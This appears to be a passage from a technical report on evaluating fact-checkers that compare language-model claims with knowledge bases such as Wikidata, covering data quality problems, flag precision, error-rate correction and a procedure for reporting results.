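The table compares this method with using only DeepSeek-V3, one of the four models, to estimate the accuracy. The last two columns give averages over 1,000 simulated audits. NELL is a collection of sports facts, and this version of FactBench contains more false facts than the one in FactCheck.

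| Dataset | Real accuracy | DeepSeek-V3's own estimate | Facts people check, ordinary sampling | Facts people check, guided sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELL | 91% | 78% | 116 | 54 |
| DBpedia | 85% | 47% | 224 | 195 |
| FactBench | 28% | 24% | 252 | 200 |

The saving is large for NELL but only 13% for DBpedia, where the models' votes gave little indication of which subjects had errors. To speed up the method for graphs with 20 million facts, the team had the four models judge 50,000 facts and trained small models to reproduce their judgements.

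The poor estimate for DBpedia follows from a simple identity. If *p* is the real share of true facts, a model that accepts every fact it judges true will report

*p* × (share of true facts it accepts) + (1 − *p*) × (share of false facts it accepts)

DeepSeek-V3 accepted 52% of DBpedia's true facts and 18% of its false ones. Since 85% of the facts are true, its estimate of DBpedia's accuracy is 0.85 × 0.52 + 0.15 × 0.18 = 0.47. An estimate can also be nearly right by luck. Llama 3.1 estimated NELL's accuracy at 88%, only three points too low, because the true facts it rejected roughly offset the 57% of false facts it accepted.

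### Accuracy by relation in Wikidata

Wikidata's accuracy varies so much between relations that a single error rate would be of little use. Li compared obscure Wikidata facts with other web sources while preparing the questions for *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*.

| Relation | Facts that passed | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| River mouth | 100% | – |
| Founding year | About 95% | – |
| Founder | 75% | Names an organisation instead of a person |
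| Creator of a sculpture | About 70% | Names the foundry that cast it |
| Screenwriter | 50% | Confuses credit for the story with credit for the script |
| Headquarters | 25% | Out of date |

Each percentage is rough because only about 120 web checks covered all the relations, and better-known entries are probably more accurate. Even so, a contradiction about a river mouth deserves much more trust than one about a company's headquarters. Wikidata still placed the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos, although the company had moved to San Jose in 2019. When Li corrected the wrong reference answers, some models that had seemed wrong turned out to be right.

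### References and rules

A reference helps only if it supports the statement and comes from a reliable source. *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues, 2021) examined 385 references in each of six languages, using crowdworkers and automatic checks. About 92% of the references supported their statements, but only 67% came from a source that met Wikipedia's reliability standards. The share of reliable sources was 91% for English, where most references led to scientific databases, and 52% for Japanese, where many led to Wikipedia.

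References to a specific Wikipedia page supported the statement 98% of the time, more often than any other kind of reference, but they add no independent evidence. References that named a source without linking to the relevant page supported the statement only 26% of the time, often because readers couldn't find the information. A checker that reports "supported, with a reference" should therefore show what kind of reference it is.

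Wikidata also has rules about how editors should use each property. In *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata*, Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues (2021) checked the whole database against five types of rule. One type limits what kind of thing can have a property, so a person or a fictional character can have an occupation but a river can't.

| Strictness of the rule | Statements that broke a rule of this type |
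|---|---|
| Mandatory | 0.08% |
| Normal | 0.76% |
| Suggested | 20.29% |

These figures measure how often statements break the rules, not how often they are false. For example, the property "towards" is meant for transport stops, but editors also use it for the direction of blood flow in veins. Those statements break the rule but may still be true. A false statement, such as a wrong date of birth, can also satisfy every rule.

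A broken mandatory rule is still a useful warning. Where a mandatory rule of this type applied, 33% of the statements that editors had permanently removed broke it, compared with 0.08% of those still in the database. If a verdict depends on a statement that breaks such a rule, the checker should send the verdict to a person.

The number of removed statements, 76.5 million between 2014 and early 2021, is also a poor measure of error. More than 20 million of the removals involved duplicate entries that editors had merged, and 61.5% of the removed dates were replaced by the same date in a different format.

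Claims that assign something to a class need particular care. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (Zhao and Takeda, 2025) confirmed classification errors and overly general links between classes in several subject areas. A program that follows a chain of such links can reach a false conclusion even if its starting point is correct.

### Out-of-date and vandalised entries

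Editors often create an entry in one concentrated effort and then leave it alone for months or years, according to *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?* (2022). The paper suggests attaching a warning to answers that may have changed, such as where Elon Musk lives. Some references include the date on which somebody last consulted the source. That date is a better guide to whether a statement is still current than the date of the entry's last edit, which may only have added a catalogue number.

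Stored dates can also show whether a model's claim used to be true. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to 3,511 questions with a Wikidata snapshot from April 2026. It sorts answers into three groups: those that name the current holder, those that name a past holder, and those that name somebody who never appears in the record. A checker could do the same for chief executives and report "true until 2023" separately from "never true".

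Test questions go out of date too. Cattaneo and colleagues checked theirs against a Wikidata snapshot of 20 July 2025 and removed those that relied on stale facts. They also cite an estimate that only 30% to 60% of the questions in several popular sets were factually correct. Two of those sets, WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions, supplied the labels for KG-Guard's tests, so some of the errors it was credited with detecting may have been correct picks.

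Vandalism is a further risk because anyone can edit Wikidata. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) traces vandalism detection back to a 2015 collection of edits. One later detector used 47 features of an edit and its author. A program that queries the live version may read a vandalised value before an editor corrects it, and a dump keeps any vandalism present on the day it was made. When a contradiction appears, comparing the Wikidata value behind it with the value in a dump from a month earlier would expose recent vandalism. It would also flag genuine changes, which a person should check anyway.

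### Checking stored statements against text

A program can help to find support for a doubtful stored statement. The method of Adam and Kliegr (2024), in *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, has four steps:

1. A query finds statements that lack a reference although Wikidata's rules require one. For Václav Havel, the former Czech president, it found 53.
2. The program searches Google for the statement's subject, relation and object, leaves out Wikipedia, and takes the first five results.
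3. Llama 3 70B reads each page one paragraph at a time. It chooses whether the paragraph contains direct proof of the statement, some indication that it is true, or neither.
4. The program counts only direct proof, and saves the paragraph and the model's explanation.

In about 15 seconds, the method found two pages supporting the statement that Havel received the Gottlieb Duttweiler Prize. It saves the relevant paragraphs so that readers can judge the evidence, which they need to do because the page that confirmed another of his awards was on an astrology website. In a second trial, GPT-4 accepted a passage as proof that bioluminescence differs from phosphorescence, although the passage didn't mention phosphorescence.

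Adam and Kliegr tested the third step on 1,719 relations that annotators had found in the abstracts of biomedical papers. They made the same number of false relations by replacing the object with another of the same type, such as one disease with another.

| | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| True relations | 764 | 955 |
| False relations | 107 | 1,612 |

About 88% of the confirmed relations were true, but the method confirmed only 44% of the true ones. It confirmed 58% of the positive correlations but only 25% of the negative ones. For many of the missed relations, the abstract worded the subject's name differently. In most of the false confirmations, the text supported only part of the relation.

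At these rates, if 99% of a knowledge base's facts were true, fewer than 2% of the unconfirmed facts would be false. The method is therefore more useful for finding references than errors.

Neither this test nor the audits of YAGO and DBpedia give an error rate for the relations in UMLS. A project can measure one for the relations it uses by sampling a few hundred of the links that decided its verdicts and having clinicians judge them. The clinicians should judge whole paths as well as single links.

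### How many flags are right

Even with a perfect knowledge base, the share of flags that are correct depends on how many claims are false. In an invented example, a checker receives 1,000 claims and settles 600, of which 10% are false. It catches 80% of the false claims (its catch rate) and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones (its false-alarm rate).

| | Flagged as contradicted | Marked as supported | Total |
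|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| True claims | 27 | 513 | 540 |
| **Total** | **75** | **525** | **600** |

Of the 75 flags, 48 are right, or 64%. With a more accurate tested model, the same checker looks much worse:

| Settled claims that are false | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96 | 24 | 80% |
| 10% | 48 | 27 | 64% |
| 5% | 24 | 28.5 | 46% |
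| 2% | 9.6 | 29.4 | 25% |

Every row uses the same checker, and only the number of errors to find changes. Precision measured on a test set where half the claims are false therefore doesn't apply to a good model's ordinary answers.

### Correcting the error rate

The checker in the example flags 75 of 600 claims, or 12.5%, although only 10% are false. If *e* is the real share of false claims, the flag rate is *e* × 80% + (1 − *e*) × 5%, which has the same form as the identity for DeepSeek-V3's estimate. Solving for *e* gives the correction:

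share of false claims = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the formula gives (12.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 10%. If only 2% of the claims were false, the checker would flag 6.5%, and the formula would give 2%.

The result depends on the accuracy of the two rates, which have to be measured on labelled claims. Suppose the 5% false-alarm rate came from 10 false alarms among 200 true claims. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.7% to 9%, and putting those two values into the formula gives error rates of about 13% and 5%. The limited number of settled claims adds uncertainty of about 3.5 points either way. When few claims are false, the formula can give a negative result, which means that at least one of the inputs is inaccurate.

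The formula also assumes that the catch rate is the same for every model. A checker that catches 80% of one model's errors, mostly wrong dates, might catch only half of another's if they are subtler. If 10% of each model's claims were false, the checker would flag 9.5% of the second model's claims, and the formula, using the rates from the first model, would put the second model's error rate at 6%, making it look more accurate than the first.

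### What the undecided claims can hide

No correction based on the settled claims can recover the error rate among the 400 undecided ones. If 30% of those are false, the overall error rate is (60 + 120) / 1,000, or 18%. Without information about the undecided claims, the overall rate could be anywhere from 6%, if all of them are true, to 46%, if all are false.

Undecided claims are probably wrong more often than decided ones, because knowledge bases contain more about well-known subjects, which models also know best. Web searches have a similar bias. *LLMpedia* reports in its limitations section that searches found no usable web evidence for 28.2% of one group of subjects, which tilted the results towards well-documented ones.

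Labelling some of the undecided claims by hand narrows the range considerably. If people check 100 of the 400 and find 30 false, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate among all 400 runs from about 22% to 40%. The overall error rate would then be between about 15% and 22%, before allowing for uncertainty in the settled claims.

### Ranking models, triage and blocking answers

These error rates are acceptable for some uses and not for others.

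Triage, in which a person reads the flagged claims first, is the easiest use to justify. In the example with 10% false claims, a person who reads the 75 flagged claims finds 48 of the 60 errors among the settled claims, but would find only seven or eight by reading 75 settled claims at random. Even when only 2% are false and three quarters of the flags are wrong, a flagged claim is about 12 times as likely to be false as a settled claim picked at random. The reader still has to sample the undecided claims, which may contain most of the errors.

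Ranking models is reasonable if they answer the same questions, the checker's coverage is similar for each model, and somebody has measured the checker's catch and false-alarm rates for each model. With 600 settled claims per model, corrected error rates have to differ by about five percentage points before the difference is clearly more than chance. Uncertainty in the catch and false-alarm rates makes the necessary gap larger.

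Blocking answers automatically requires far fewer false alarms. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of true claims, independently of one another, an answer with ten settled claims, all true, has a 40% chance of being flagged at least once, so a program that blocked every flagged answer would withhold many that were entirely right. Blocking makes sense only for narrow types of claim where the checker has been measured to raise very few false alarms, or where missing an error would be much worse than withholding an answer. A drug that the knowledge base lists as contraindicated could meet the second condition, but the program should then refer the user to a person instead of giving no answer.

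A lack of flags doesn't make an answer safe to release unread. In the example, 12 of the 525 claims the checker marks as supported are false, and it has no verdict on another 400.

### A procedure for reporting results

1. **Label a sample by hand.** Draw answers at random from ordinary use and run the checker on them. Then take up to 100 claims from each of the three verdicts, and have two people label them without seeing what the checker decided. Multiply the share of false claims in each group by the group's share of all claims, and add the results. For the invented example, that is 7.5% × 64% + 52.5% × 2.3% + 40% × 30%, or 18%. This estimate needs no correction formula, because people supply all the labels and the checker only sorts the claims, much as the language models do for Marchesin and colleagues.

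2. **Report coverage beside every score.** "10% of settled claims were false, and the checker settled 60% of 1,000 claims" is much more informative than "90% accurate". Give the interval too, and separate figures for each type of claim if there are enough of them. Claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, so the calculation should treat answers, not claims, as the independent units.

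3. **Date the snapshot.** Record the release of the knowledge base, the dates of the answers, and the versions of the tested and checking models. Wikidata grew from 20 million statements in 2015 to 1.2 billion in 2023, according to Razniewski and colleagues, so the same answers can get different verdicts and higher coverage from a later copy.

4. **Read the flags.** Sort a sample of them into real errors, wrong stored values, outdated values, wrong links and misread claims. If most of the false alarms come from wrong links, as they did for Garrido-Merchán and Puente, a newer copy of the knowledge base won't help. If they involve one property, such as headquarters, the checker can stop giving contradictions for that property until somebody has found a better source.

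5. **Recheck when the tested model changes.** A new model may make fewer errors, which lowers the share of right flags, or different ones, which changes the catch rate. Label a new sample before comparing its score with the old model's. Do the same after changing the checking model or the knowledge base, and run the new version on the old answers as well, to see how much of the change in the score comes from the checker.
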